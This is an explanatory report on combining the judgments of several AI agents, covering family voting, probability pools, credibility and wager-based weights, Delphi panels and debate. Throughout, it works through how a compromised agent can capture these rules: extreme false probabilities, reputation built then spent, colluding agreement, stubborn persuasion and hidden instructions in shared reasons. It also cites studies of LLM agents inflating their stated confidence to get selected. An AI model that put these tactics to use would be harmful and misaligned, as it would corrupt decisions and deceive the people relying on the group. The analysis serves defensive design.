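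The alternative is for a trusted authority to check who is behind each agent. *The Sybil Attack* concludes that without such an authority, these attacks are always possible except under unrealistic conditions. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes trusted certification as the only approach that could eliminate them. But it notes that the authority must give each party exactly one identity, and that *The Sybil Attack* offers no method for ensuring this.

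A company that starts all seven agents itself can count them. Certification matters when outsiders can add agents, and each certificate should then identify the person or company responsible for the agent, not just the program. Certification limits how many votes one party gets, but it doesn't make the votes independent, because seven certified owners may all use the same model.

### One vote per model family

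A designer can reduce the influence of near-identical agents by holding a vote within each model family and then giving each family one vote. A family is a set of models with a common architecture and similar training. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested this on 17 models that answer questions about images. The models came from eight families, and five belonged to the same one.

On the largest of three tests, the correlation between models was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them, so models from different families were only somewhat more independent. Bugaud estimates from the main patterns in the models' errors that the 17 models were worth only 2.5 to 3.6 independent voters, depending on the test.

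Family voting was meant to help on questions where the best model was right but lost the ordinary vote, which weighted models by their accuracy. These made up 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions, and family voting, which also used such weights, got 18% to 26% of them right. Losses on other questions roughly cancelled this gain. On the largest test, family voting corrected 375 wrong answers but made 404 right ones wrong. On a test that required reading text in images, overall accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.3% because weak families gained influence.

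A softer correction worked slightly better. It reduced each model's weight according to the size of its family, without cutting the family to a single vote, and gave more weight to families with a strong member. This improved accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 points on all three tests. Such small gains would hardly justify the effort for accuracy alone, but family voting could matter more against hostile agents, which Bugaud did not test.

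Suppose four of the seven purchasing agents run on model X, two on Y and one on Z. If supplier B finds a flaw in X, it controls four of seven votes in an ordinary count, but only one of three when each model family has one vote. But B could also win the family vote by corrupting the three agents on Y and Z, even though they would lose an ordinary vote if the other four chose A. Family voting works best when each family is hard to corrupt, and it gives an attacker a strong reason to target the smallest.

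An attacker could also retrain an existing model slightly and register it as a new family. The designer would need to check the model's origin or compare its errors with those of known models. Bugaud found that grouping models by their errors recovered the real families fairly well, but an attacker could add a few differences to avoid a match.

### Choosing agents that fail differently

A designer can also account for shared errors when choosing agents. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, start with the most accurate model, then repeatedly add the one whose answers provide the most new information about the truth, given the answers of those already chosen. They tested the method with 12 models on medical questions they had converted to true-or-false form.

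With five models, their method had an error rate of 16.3%, compared with 17.0% for taking the five most accurate. The five most accurate included several closely related OpenAI models, while their method also chose models from Alibaba, Moonshot and Google. Another method, which rewarded accuracy but penalized every overlap in answers, did not work well. It chose a model that ranked eleventh of the 12 in accuracy, and the method's error rate stayed at about 17.3%.

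Turkmen and colleagues also show why adding models eventually stops helping. In their mathematical model, each AI model gets a hidden score on every question and answers wrongly if the score falls below a threshold. Part of the score is common to all the AI models, so a hard question lowers all their scores together. If each is right with probability α and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, then even the best possible way of combining infinitely many answers leaves an error rate of

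Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For models that are right 80% of the time, with a correlation of 0.55 (the average in the medical test), the limit is about 13%. An unlimited number of models would thus remove only about a third of a single model's errors.

Choosing agents this way requires test questions that resemble the real ones and have known answers. It also assumes that the agents will behave the same way on real questions as they did on the test. A compromised agent could answer every test question honestly, and even add a useful perspective, but promote supplier B only when a contract is at stake.

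### Overturning a wrong majority

The remaining option is to let a correct minority win, but it is difficult to recognize one. *Minority Sentinel* had three models from different companies answer 1,754 questions and debate for two rounds. They ended up split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right in 25.5% of those cases. Always siding with it would have lowered overall accuracy by 19 points.

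The study instead trained a small statistical program to decide when to overturn the majority. The program used 22 features of each debate, such as how often agents endorsed each side's reasoning, whether the lone agent kept its position and whether it introduced new arguments. It overturned 48 decisions, 39 of them correctly, which raised accuracy by 1.71 points. When GPT-4o judged the same debates, it overturned 70 decisions correctly and 94 wrongly, which lowered accuracy by 1.37 points.

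Shared errors help explain why GPT-4o did badly. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrate weaker models because they accept wrong answers they would also have given. The statistical program partly avoids this problem, although eight of its features also came from GPT-4o. Removing those features reduced the gain by only 0.29 points.

The gain of 1.71 points is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each set of questions using that set's results. The best single threshold for all the sets gave a gain of 1.08 points. The experiment also included no hostile agents. An attacker that knew the features could tell its agent to hold its position, offer new arguments and point out supposed errors. In six of the nine wrongly overturned cases, the mistaken lone agent already behaved much like a correct one without trying to deceive. A method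 that rescues honest minorities can therefore let one compromised agent overrule two honest ones.

Checking the agents' arguments may be safer. The method in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* breaks each agent's reasoning into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, forming a tree that branches wherever the agents start to disagree. At each branch, another language model sees the shared steps and the next few steps on each side, then picks the side with the better reasoning. The researchers also trained this model not to favor a side just because more agents support it.

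They tested the method with small Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. On school mathematics problems where the majority was wrong but a minority was right, it recovered 65% of the correct answers, compared with 7% for a model that judged the full responses. When the majority was right, it kept the correct answer 97% of the time. On average, it beat majority voting by about 3.2 points across four sets of questions. The gain was smaller with stronger agents. On the school problems, it was 3.3 to 4.1 points with the smallest Llama model but only 0.4 to 0.7 with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

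This design also partly protects against duplicated agents, because ten copies of one argument form a single branch. But the system can still fall back on the majority when it can't settle a disagreement.

If every agent makes the same mistake, the method can't help, because the tree contains no correct branch. It is also better suited to arithmetic, where a model can find an error by reading the steps, than to claims like the one about supplier B's failed restore, which a verifier has to check against the source.

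## Pooling probabilities and weighting agents

A vote counts an agent that is barely convinced the same as one that is almost certain. If agents report probabilities instead, the aggregator can take their doubts into account, but a hostile agent can exaggerate its confidence. Suppose the company asks ten agents how likely it is that supplier A's software can restore its files overnight. The company then needs an opinion pool, which is a rule for merging the ten probabilities into one.

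### Three opinion pools

Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, classified the methods that statisticians had proposed for this task. The simplest is the linear pool, which is a weighted average. If agent i reports the probability pᵢ and has weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the pooled probability is

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The main advantage of linear pooling is that an orchestrator can't change the result for one event by adding or removing other events, because the pooled probability of each event depends only on the agents' probabilities for that event. Dietrich and List (2014) explain in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that, when there are more than two possible outcomes, only linear pools have this property and also leave a unanimous opinion unchanged.

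The logarithmic pool averages odds on a logarithmic scale. A probability p corresponds to odds of p/(1 − p), so 0.7 means odds of 7 to 3. For a yes-or-no question, the pool is

log[P/(1 − P)] = w₁·log[p₁/(1 − p₁)] + … + wₙ·log[pₙ/(1 − pₙ)]

With more than two options, logarithmic pooling takes the weighted geometric mean of the probabilities for each option and rescales the results to add up to 1. Its advantage is that new public evidence has the same effect whether the agents update on it before pooling or the aggregator does so afterwards.

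However, an orchestrator can manipulate this pool by choosing which options to list. Suppose one agent gives suppliers A, B and C chances of 50%, 40% and 10% of being the best choice, and another gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. If the question is only whether A is the best, both agents answer 50%, and the pooled probability is also 50%. If the orchestrator lists all three suppliers, the geometric means are 50%, 20% and 20%, and rescaling them to total 100% raises A to 56%.

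Full Bayesian updating treats the reports as evidence. In the approach that *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* describes, the decision maker uses them to update its own prior opinion. Suppose that everyone starts from the same prior odds o₀, and that each agent then sees separate evidence, independent of the others' evidence once the true answer is fixed. Agent i's odds oᵢ equal o₀ times the strength of its evidence, so that strength is oᵢ/o₀. The pooled odds are

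O = o₀ · (o₁/o₀) · (o₂/o₀) · … · (oₙ/o₀)

Under these assumptions, the formula uses all the agents' evidence and counts each piece exactly once.

The choice of pool can greatly change the combined probability. If nine agents all report 0.7, the linear and logarithmic pools both give 0.7. Bayesian updating from an even prior multiplies nine odds of 7/3, which gives about 2,050 to 1, or a probability of 0.9995. Dietrich and List favor the logarithmic pool when the agents share the same information, and multiplication when each agent's information is private. If all nine agents read the same product page, multiplication counts that page nine times. If each agent tested a different server, the tests support one another, so 0.7 is too low.

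### One false report

Now supplier B steers a tenth agent, which reports 0.000001. The table shows how this affects the three equally weighted pools and three defenses. The last column shows how many such reports B would need to push the result below 50% against the nine honest agents.

| Rule | Nine honest reports of 0.7 | After one false report | False reports needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 0.70 | 0.63 | 4 |
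| Logarithmic pool | 0.70 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Bayesian updating, even prior | 0.9995 | 0.002 | 1 |
| Bayesian updating, reports limited to 0.05–0.95 | 0.9995 | 0.99 | 3 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest report | 0.70 | 0.70 | 5 |
| Median | 0.70 | 0.70 | 9 |

In the linear pool, one agent in ten can move the result by at most 0.1, but Bayesian updating has no such limit. In log-odds, an honest report of 0.7 adds 0.85 and the false report subtracts 13.8, so the false report cancels about 16 honest ones. A report of exactly zero would bring both the logarithmic pool and Bayesian updating to zero, whatever the others reported.

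Bayesian updating uses evidence best because it lets one very confident agent outweigh many moderately confident ones, but this also makes it the easiest rule to capture. Suppose the tenth agent is honest and has watched the software fail to restore the files. The company should then trust it over the nine moderately confident agents, as Bayesian updating does, while the linear pool still gives 63%. But any rule that uses only the reported probabilities would give the same result if the tenth agent were lying and reported the same number.

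Guo and Kong (2024) prove a strict version of this in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*. Suppose one honest agent is fully informed and reports 0 or 1, while the other honest agents have no information and report 0.5. One adversary reports the opposite of the informed agent. The aggregator then receives one 0, one 1 and the remaining 0.5s whichever answer is true, so it can do no better than 50%, however many uninformed honest agents are added. But this is a worst case, and most groups have more than one agent with some information.

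### What trimming, caps and the median lose

A cap stops any single report from counting as overwhelming evidence. If the aggregator treats every report below 0.05 as 0.05 and every report above 0.95 as 0.95, Bayesian updating still gives 99% after the false report, but it would also give 99% if the tenth agent had really watched the software fail. A looser cap, from 0.01 to 0.99, gives a sincere warning more influence, but B then needs only two false reports.

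Trimming removes the most extreme reports on each side and averages the rest. If only one agent has the relevant evidence and its report is an outlier, trimming discards that report completely. The designer also has to guess how many attackers there are. An attacker that knows how much the rule trims can choose a number just moderate enough to be kept.

Guo and Kong show that trimming is nevertheless the best rule in a simpler setting. The agents answer only yes or no, and the honest ones are equally accurate, but the designer doesn't know how their errors are correlated. Up to k adversaries know the true answer, see the honest reports and coordinate their own. The rule removes k yes answers and k no answers, then uses the share of yes answers among the rest as the pooled probability. With seven yeses, three noes and k = 1, that is 6/8, or 75%.

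"Best" here means the rule minimizes worst-case regret. Regret is how much larger the rule's absolute error is than that of an aggregator that knows how the honest agents' information fits together. The result holds only up to a certain share of adversaries, above which the best rule ignores the agents. If honest agents are right 70% of the time and the prior is even, that limit is 2/7, the same as for majority voting in a large group.

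If the company cares about squared error, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the designer must also know the prior and the agents' accuracy. Without those, no rule has a better worst case than always answering 50%.

Guo and Kong also tested their rules on 100 image classifiers and added hostile ones that always contradicted the honest majority. Plain averaging got much worse as the number of hostile classifiers grew. A simple majority vote did nearly as well as the theoretically best rule, because the honest classifiers were already right most of the time. When the added classifiers were few and answered at random, plain averaging sometimes beat the robust rule, which was too cautious.

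This work belongs to a field called robust forecast aggregation. *Algorithmic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2024) describes the field's central problem as a game in which the designer picks a rule and nature picks the situation in which that rule performs worst. Much of the field assumes honest agents. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) still listed how to handle experts who want to influence the result as an open question, and the literature review in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) cites Guo and Kong as its example of work on adversarial experts.

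Of the methods in the table, the median resists the most false reports but makes the least use of evidence. It gives 0.7 whether one agent reports 0.7 or nine agents do so on independent evidence. It is a sensible choice when the agents have mostly read the same material, because there is then little separate evidence to lose.

### Weights from confidence

All these rules can give some agents more weight than others. The easiest way is to weight each agent by its stated confidence, but this also makes capture easier. Suppose nine honest agents rate their confidence at 2 out of 10, the hostile agent claims 10, and the linear pool uses these ratings as weights. The pooled probability drops from 0.63 to 0.45, so B wins with one false report instead of four. In the networked experiment described below, Lee and colleagues also let faulty agents falsify their confidence.

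Weighting agents by their confidence can reduce accuracy even when they are all honest. In *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026) pooled the answers of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. On medical exam questions, weighting the models by their own certainty lowered accuracy from 76.5% with equal weights to 74.4%, because weak models were overconfident. On general exam questions, it raised accuracy from 85.2% to 86.6%.

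Luo and colleagues also built a forecasting test in which good evidence often shows that an outcome is close to a coin toss. The model with the best evidence is then the least certain, so weighting by certainty favors models with worse evidence. On this test, weighting by certainty did much worse than equal weights.

### Building a reputation and spending it

A track record is harder to fake than a claim of confidence. In Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, each agent starts with a credibility score, for example 0.5, which changes after every question:

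new score = old score × (1 + η·c·r)

Here r is the grade of the group's answer, from −1 to 1, c is how much the agent contributed to that answer, and η is the learning rate. The contribution can be a Shapley value, which is the average change in the grade when the agent's answer is added to each possible subset of the others. Shapley values take too much computation when agents talk to one another, so in that case a language model estimates the contributions from the transcript.

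The researchers tested groups of five agents running small models from 2024 or earlier, and told three in each group to introduce subtle errors. On school mathematics, giving the coordinator the credibility scores raised the accuracy of a Qwen2.5 7B group from 65% to 75.5%. A plain majority vote was even more accurate on these problems, although most of the agents were hostile. The hostile agents occasionally switched to the right answer after discussion, which a more determined attacker might not do.

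The method also depends heavily on the judge. Ebrahimi and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to grade the answers. When they replaced it with the much weaker Llama 3.2 3B, the Qwen group's accuracy on school mathematics fell by 54%. They note that if a judge can reliably grade answers to hard tasks, it may be simpler to have it do the tasks itself.

A patient attacker can also build up a good score with honest answers, then exploit it once. Suppose η is 0.1 and each of five agents gets an equal share of the credit, so c is 0.2. Each fully successful answer raises an agent's score by 2%, so 35 of them double it from 0.5 to 1. Supplier B's agent then helps push through a bad contract. Even if it takes all the blame, with c = 1 and r = −1, its score falls only to 0.9, and six more fully successful answers restore it. The penalty may also come months later, when the company first needs to restore its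 files.

Harsher penalties would help, but an agent with a low score can return under a new name if newcomers start at 0.5. The company could also keep separate records for large and small decisions, so that B can't earn influence over a contract by answering trivial questions. Large decisions are rare, though, so the company would have little evidence of how well each agent handles them.

### Weights from agreement with other agents

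If the company knew each agent's accuracy, it could calculate the best weights. Ai and colleagues show that when agents' errors are independent, the most accurate possible rule is a weighted vote. An agent that is right with probability x on questions with K options gets the weight

w = ln[(K − 1)x/(1 − x)]

This method is called Optimal Weight. When a question has two possible answers, an agent with 70% accuracy gets a weight of 0.85 and one with 90% accuracy gets 2.20, so one agent at 90% outvotes two at 70%. The weight has no upper limit. An agent that appears to be right 99.9% of the time gets 6.9, enough to outvote eight agents at 70%, so a compromised agent with a near-perfect test record could decide most questions alone.

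The true accuracies are usually unknown, so Ai and colleagues estimate them from how often the agents agree. With two options and independent errors, the chance that agents with accuracies x and y give the same answer is xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). A program can therefore look for the accuracies that best fit the observed agreement rates, without an answer key.

Colluding agents can exploit this by always agreeing with each other. Suppose five honest agents are right 80% of the time, while two compromised agents always give identical answers that are right 70% of the time. Fitting accuracies to the agreement rates gives estimates of about 76% for the honest agents and 86% for the colluders. With the resulting weights, the two colluders win whenever one honest agent sides with them, whereas in an ordinary majority vote they would need two honest agents.

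In 2017, Prelec and colleagues proposed the "surprisingly popular" rule. Each person gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the rule picks the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose five of seven agents say that A's software can restore the files overnight, and expect 90% of the group to agree. The other two have read the incident report and say no, but expect 80% to say yes because they think few agents have seen the report. The agents predict on average that 13% will say no, but 29% do, so the rule picks "no".

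This rule can let an informed minority win, but a hostile agent can imitate one. If six honest agents vote yes and each expects 10% of the group to vote no, a single hostile agent can vote no and predict that nobody will. "No" then gets 14% of the votes against an average prediction of 9%, so the rule selects it despite the six yes votes.

Ai and colleagues adapted the rule to language models by estimating the predictions from past answers. It generally did worse than majority voting, and they suggest that these models share fewer of the systematic biases that the rule corrects in people. Their alternative, Inverse Surprising Popularity, compares each answer's votes with what the agents would have predicted had they chosen a different answer. With two options, this amounts to a weighted vote. Each agent's weight is 1 plus its average agreement with the others, on a scale where 0 is the level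 expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their version of the original rule subtracts this agreement instead of adding it, so it gives less weight to the agents that agree most with the others, which are often the most accurate.

In a simulation with two options and agents that were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time, the original rule scored 79.9%, majority voting 85.1% and the inverse rule 90.5%. Tests on real questions used GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, all from 2024:

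| Questions | Majority vote | Inverse Surprising Popularity | Optimal Weight, estimated | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two answers people prefer | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| General exam questions | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Who will drop out of a maternal health program | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

Most of these gains are around one percentage point, but on exam questions where at least two models had picked the same wrong option, estimated Optimal Weight scored 24.8% and majority voting scored 17.2%. None of these tests included hostile agents.

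The inverse rule is slightly less accurate than Optimal Weight, but it limits each agent's influence because no weight can exceed 2. In the example with two colluders and five honest agents, the colluders would still need two honest agents to side with them. The inverse rule is therefore safer when outsiders supply some of the agents.

### Paying for honest probabilities

Another approach is to make honesty pay. A scoring rule grades a reported probability once the outcome is known, and the Brier score does this with a squared error. If r is the report and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the penalty is (r − y)². An agent that believes the probability is q expects a penalty of

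q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The agent's report affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest when r = q. An agent that believes 0.7 therefore expects a penalty of 0.21 if it reports 0.7, 0.25 if it reports 0.5, and 0.30 if it reports 1. Economists call the rule strictly proper because an agent minimizes its expected penalty only by reporting what it believes.

This works only if the agent cares about the score and nothing else. Suppose the company fines agents $1,000 times their Brier penalty. Supplier B's agent believes 0.7 but reports almost zero, which raises its expected fine by 0.7² × $1,000, or $490. If the lie wins B a contract worth $200,000, the gain far exceeds the added fine. To deter the lie, the company would have to raise the multiplier from $1,000 to more than $400,000. The fine also has no effect on an agent that nobody has trained or instructed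 to care about it, unless the agent's owner pays.

Agents that share their earnings can also gain by coordinating their reports. Suppose one agent believes an event has a probability of 0.6 and another believes it is 0.8. If both report honestly, their penalties total 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20 if the event happens and 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.00 if it doesn't. If both report 0.7 instead, the totals are 0.18 and 0.98. Their total penalty is 0.02 lower either way, and the company doesn't learn that they disagreed.

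Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, study a common case in which agents benefit from being selected as well as from their scores. The platform passes on only the contributions with the highest reported confidence. If an agent must exaggerate its confidence by d to cross the cutoff, its expected Brier penalty rises by only d². Exaggerating by 0.05 adds 0.0025 times the weight of the score to the penalty, so near the cutoff even a small benefit from selection makes lying worthwhile.

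They tested this with two agents each from Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which competed for two places on 200 web searches. When the instructions rewarded only selection, the agents raised their reported confidence by an average of 0.218, and 95.8% of the eligible agents crossed the cutoff. Adding a Brier score reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. In a separate test, agents could use a tool that calculated the expected payoff of each possible report, and 75.3% crossed the cutoff even with the Brier score. Better calculation apparently helped them exploit the rule, so more capable agents may need better incentives than a score alone.

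### Wagers and audits

Luo and colleagues designed a wagering mechanism, WALLA, that uses bets as weights. Each agent reports a probability and places a wager w, and the aggregator weights the probabilities by the wagers. When the outcome is known, the agent receives

w · (s − b − c·w)

Here s is the agent's own score, b is a benchmark based only on the other agents, and c is a constant that penalizes large wagers. Because b doesn't depend on the agent's own report, reporting honestly maximizes its expected score. The wager with the highest expected payout is the expected value of s − b, divided by 2c, or zero if the agent expects to do worse than the benchmark. An agent that cares only about its payout therefore reveals how much better than the others it expects to do.

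WALLA trains a small network for each model to choose its wagers. In one test, eight copies of a medical model answered research questions, but only one copy, chosen at random each time, received the relevant abstract. Accuracy was 67.2% with equal weights and 87.1% with WALLA, because copies learned to bet more when they had the abstract. When four different models answered medical exam questions, WALLA scored 81.2%, compared with 76.5% for equal weights and 79.8% for the best single model.

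The first version of WALLA uses the other agents' average score as the benchmark, which allows a risk-free profit. If the others disagree, an agent can report the weighted average of their probabilities with a small wager and beat the benchmark whatever happens, by the same arithmetic that rewards the two coordinating agents. The second version prevents this by using the score of the others' average report as the benchmark, but an agent may then gain when a rival's forecast improves.

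Neither version stops an agent that is willing to lose money. In the medical exam test, the four models placed average wagers of 0.03 to 0.11. A hostile agent that replaced one of them and wagered 1 would typically get at least 80% of the total weight. With the constants Luo and colleagues used, it could lose at most 1.5 units per question. If a unit is worth $1,000, B could take over the pool for at most $1,500 per question. A cap on wagers would make this harder, but would also limit the influence of an agent that knows more.

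Zhou and colleagues try to remove agents' reason to lie. Their method, audited pivot scoring, deducts whatever an agent gains by being selected from its pay, then charges it for the value the platform loses by passing over other agents. The platform checks a random sample of contributions, including ones it didn't select, and scales up the resulting payments to make up for those it didn't check. Finally, it adds a Brier score. If the platform knows the benefit of selection exactly, honesty is the only best strategy for an agent acting alone.

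With the payoff tool, only 0.8% of agents crossed the cutoff under this design. A simpler rule, which deducts the benefit of selection and adds a Brier score, let 2.1% cross. In 92.5% of searches, the simpler rule selected exactly the agents that honest reports would have selected, compared with 85.5% for the full design. But the full design tolerates errors better. When the platform misjudged the benefit of selection by 5%, the full design still made the same selection as honest reports in 46.5% of cases, compared with about 15% for the simpler rule.

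Checking fewer contributions saves money but makes payments more variable. When the platform checked only 10% of them, the variance of the payments was 15 to 30 times as high as with full checking, depending on the task. The guarantee doesn't cover collusion or any benefit that the platform can't observe. The company knows what its contract is worth to supplier B, but it doesn't know which agents B has steered, so it can't deduct that benefit from their pay.

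## Independent answers before discussion

Voting and pooling both work best when each agent forms its own judgment. Agents that read one another's answers first may just repeat them. A blind round, in which every agent answers before seeing the others' answers, prevents this. The agents can still discuss and revise their answers afterward.

Human panels tried this long before language models existed. In the 1950s RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method for questions that only expert judgment could answer. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an early trial in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cripple American arms production. Their first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000. After five questionnaires the highest was only about twice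 the lowest, but nobody could check whether the estimates were right.

### How a Delphi panel works

*Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) describes a procedure with three basic features. The organizers don't reveal who gave which answer. The panel answers in several rounds and gets controlled feedback between them, usually a statistical summary such as the median. The group's answer is also a statistic, so the panelists don't have to agree on a text.

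Anonymity is meant to stop a famous or forceful panelist from swaying the rest. For AI agents, the equivalent is to hide which model or company produced each answer.

*The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) describes the usual procedure, in which a small monitor team writes a questionnaire, summarizes the replies, and uses them to write the next questionnaire. In an experiment Klaus Brockhoff reports in the same book, German bank employees estimated how much banks had spent on fixed-interest securities in 1972. A computer showed them the median estimate and asked those furthest from it for their reasons. One replied that 1972 had been an especially good year for selling securities. The computer passed this reason to the whole panel anonymously before the second round.

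### Evidence from human panels

In 1968 Dalkey began a series of experiments at RAND in which UCLA students answered factual questions from memory. More often than not, anonymous feedback (the Delphi method) made a group's estimates more accurate, while face-to-face discussion made them less accurate. However, Brockhoff described Delphi's advantage in these experiments as not significant.

Rowe and Wright counted the results of later comparisons in a 1999 review:

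| Delphi compared with | Delphi better | Delphi worse | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combining the answers of people who never interact | 12 studies | 2 | 2 |
| Ordinary group discussion | 5 studies | 1 | 2 |

Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures, though their tally ignores how large each difference was. They warn that laboratory versions differed a lot from the original method, for example in how much the panelists knew and what feedback they received. They suspect that a properly run Delphi would do better.

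Other reviewers were much harsher. In 1974, Harold Sackman, also at RAND, compared Delphi studies with professional standards for experiments and questionnaires and found that they fell short on sampling, reliability and other points. Sackman recommended that institutions stop using conventional Delphi until somebody had validated it. Woudenberg concluded in 1991 that no evidence showed Delphi to be more accurate than other methods of judgment. Woudenberg thought panels converge mainly because the group statistic pressures members to conform, not because members learn from one another.

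An early RAND experiment supports part of Woudenberg's explanation. Dalkey, Brown and Cochran (1970), in *The Delphi Method, IV*, had two groups answer 20 general-knowledge questions and then revise their answers. Telling panelists where their answers ranked brought no improvement over giving them the group's median and quartiles. Adding a relevant fact to the median and quartiles significantly improved accuracy. A second round therefore seems most useful when it spreads facts that some panelists lacked. Convergence alone is weak evidence of accuracy, because a panel can converge on a false number.

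### The moderator can steer the panel

The moderator of a Delphi panel has much of an orchestrator's power. It chooses the questions, reports the statistics, decides which reasons to pass on, and ends the rounds. Anonymity makes misconduct by the moderator harder to detect, because the panelists can't ask one another what they answered.

Several experimenters tested this by giving their panels false feedback. In a 1971 study of goals for a school of education, Cyphert and Gant told panelists that the group had rated a goal high when it had actually rated it low. The panelists then rated it well above average. Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer, in a chapter of Linstone and Turoff's book, also found that answers moved toward the false feedback.

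An experiment with US Air Force officers in the 1970s had a better control. Two groups of thirty officers judged the same thirty factual statements, and each group received false statistics on a different half of them, so each served as the control for the other. The false statistics were highly effective at moving the groups' answers to the values the experimenter wanted, and additional rounds increased the effect. In another experiment, people estimated the areas of irregular shapes. They had more than enough mathematical training for the task, but most still moved toward a false group answer.

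These experiments used people, but Ko and colleagues found that language models that make the final decision for a group also tend to go along with a false majority. A company can limit the moderator's power by having a simple program calculate the statistics and publish all the answers without names. Each agent can then check that its own answer is on the list and recalculate the median.

Reasons are harder to share safely. If the moderator summarizes them, it can leave out the ones that hurt supplier B. If it passes them on word for word, a compromised agent can use them to send hidden instructions to the others. It might be safest to pass on only short factual claims, each with a source the other agents can open.

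### One agent that never updates

Open discussion is vulnerable even without a moderator. Suppose three agents estimate a fair yearly price for the software, in thousands of dollars. Two are honest and start at 96 and 104. The third works for supplier B and always says 130. In each round, the honest agents replace their estimates with the average of all three.

| Round | Honest agents | Supplier B's agent | Median |
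|---|---|---|---|
| Blind answers | 96 and 104 | 130 | 104 |
| 1 | 110 and 110 | 130 | 110 |
| 2 | 116.7 and 116.7 | 130 | 116.7 |
| 3 | 121.1 and 121.1 | 130 | 121.1 |
| 5 | 126.0 and 126.0 | 130 | 126.0 |

The average distance between the honest agents' answers and 130 shrinks by a third each round, so with enough rounds B can bring them as close to 130 as B likes. In the blind round, B's agent can't move the median outside the range of the honest answers. Taking the median after the discussion no longer helps, because the honest answers have already moved toward 130.

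Repeated averaging of this kind is known as the DeGroot model. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds that people stay partly attached to their first opinion. Suppose each honest agent gives weight a to its own first answer and 1 − a to the group's current average. If k of the n agents never move and all hold the same position, the average honest answer ends up this fraction of the way from its starting point to theirs:

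k(1 − a) / [k(1 − a) + na]

If a is 0, the fraction is 1, so a single stubborn agent eventually moves the honest agents all the way to its own answer, whatever the size of the group. If a is 1/2, the stubborn agent in the example moves the honest average a quarter of the way, from 100 to 107.5, and Supplier B's two agents out of seven would move it 22% of the way. With the same weights, a moderator that reported a false average would move every honest agent half of the way to it, however large the group, while a lone stubborn agent among seven would move them an eighth of the way to its answer.

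*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) tested the Friedkin–Johnsen model on several families of language models and found that it described how their opinions changed surprisingly well. The paper also shows mathematically how one hostile agent can take over a group's consensus. idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Samira Abedini, who explains that such an agent keeps arguing for its position through the normal channels and doesn't need to break into the other agents or change their instructions. A security check that looks for intrusions would probably miss it.

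Repeated averaging can also go wrong when every agent is honest. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic each distort probabilities in their own way when exchanging them as messages. Llama 4 Scout, for example, shifted them all downward. In groups that averaged freely, lopsided distortions built up over 20 rounds into a confident consensus far from the correct value of 0.50. Groups whose agents kept giving weight to their first answers drifted much less.

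However, an honest agent that gives half its weight to its first answer will also give too little weight to a colleague who has found the incident report. The agent would do better to keep its first answer when others merely disagree, and give it up when they provide evidence it can check.

### When social influence helps a crowd

Experiments with people have had conflicting results on whether influence makes a crowd less accurate. In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 students answer factual questions about Switzerland five times in a row. Only some of them saw the other students' estimates between attempts. Seeing these estimates made the students' answers more alike and the students more confident, but it didn't make the group more accurate.

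Becker, Brackbill and Centola found in 2017 that when people exchanged estimates in networks where everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate. The people furthest from the truth tended to revise their estimates the most, which pulled the average toward the right answer. In networks where one person was connected to everyone else, the group tended to follow that person, whether or not that person was right.

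This benefit depends on accurate agents revising their answers less than inaccurate ones, and an attacker can easily break that link. Supplier B's agent, for example, is wrong and never revises. Equal connections limit how many agents it can influence directly, but it still won in the three-agent example, where connections were equal.

### Does debate improve the answers of language models?

AI researchers usually call such a discussion a debate, although the agents may not take opposing sides. The agents typically answer alone first, as in a blind round. They then read one another's answers, revise their own over several rounds, and vote at the end.

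In the experiments by Choi and colleagues, an immediate vote on the first answers was more accurate on average than the best debate procedure. The gap was largest for centralized debate, in which one agent combines the others' responses. With Qwen2.5-7B, two rounds of centralized debate averaged 65.5%, and the vote averaged 76.9%. Almost all of this gap came from two sets of mathematics questions. In arithmetic, the vote scored 99% and centralized debate 43%. In professional medicine, centralized debate did slightly better than the vote, 81.6% to 79.4%.

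Choi and colleagues explain why debate might not help with a model that works like an urn of colored balls. Each color stands for an answer, and a share p of the balls has the color of the right one. An agent answers by drawing a ball at random. After reading its peers' answers, it adds one ball of the matching color for each. If the urn held S balls and the agent reads m answers from peers whose average share of right balls is q, the expected new share is

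(S·p + m·q) / (S + m)

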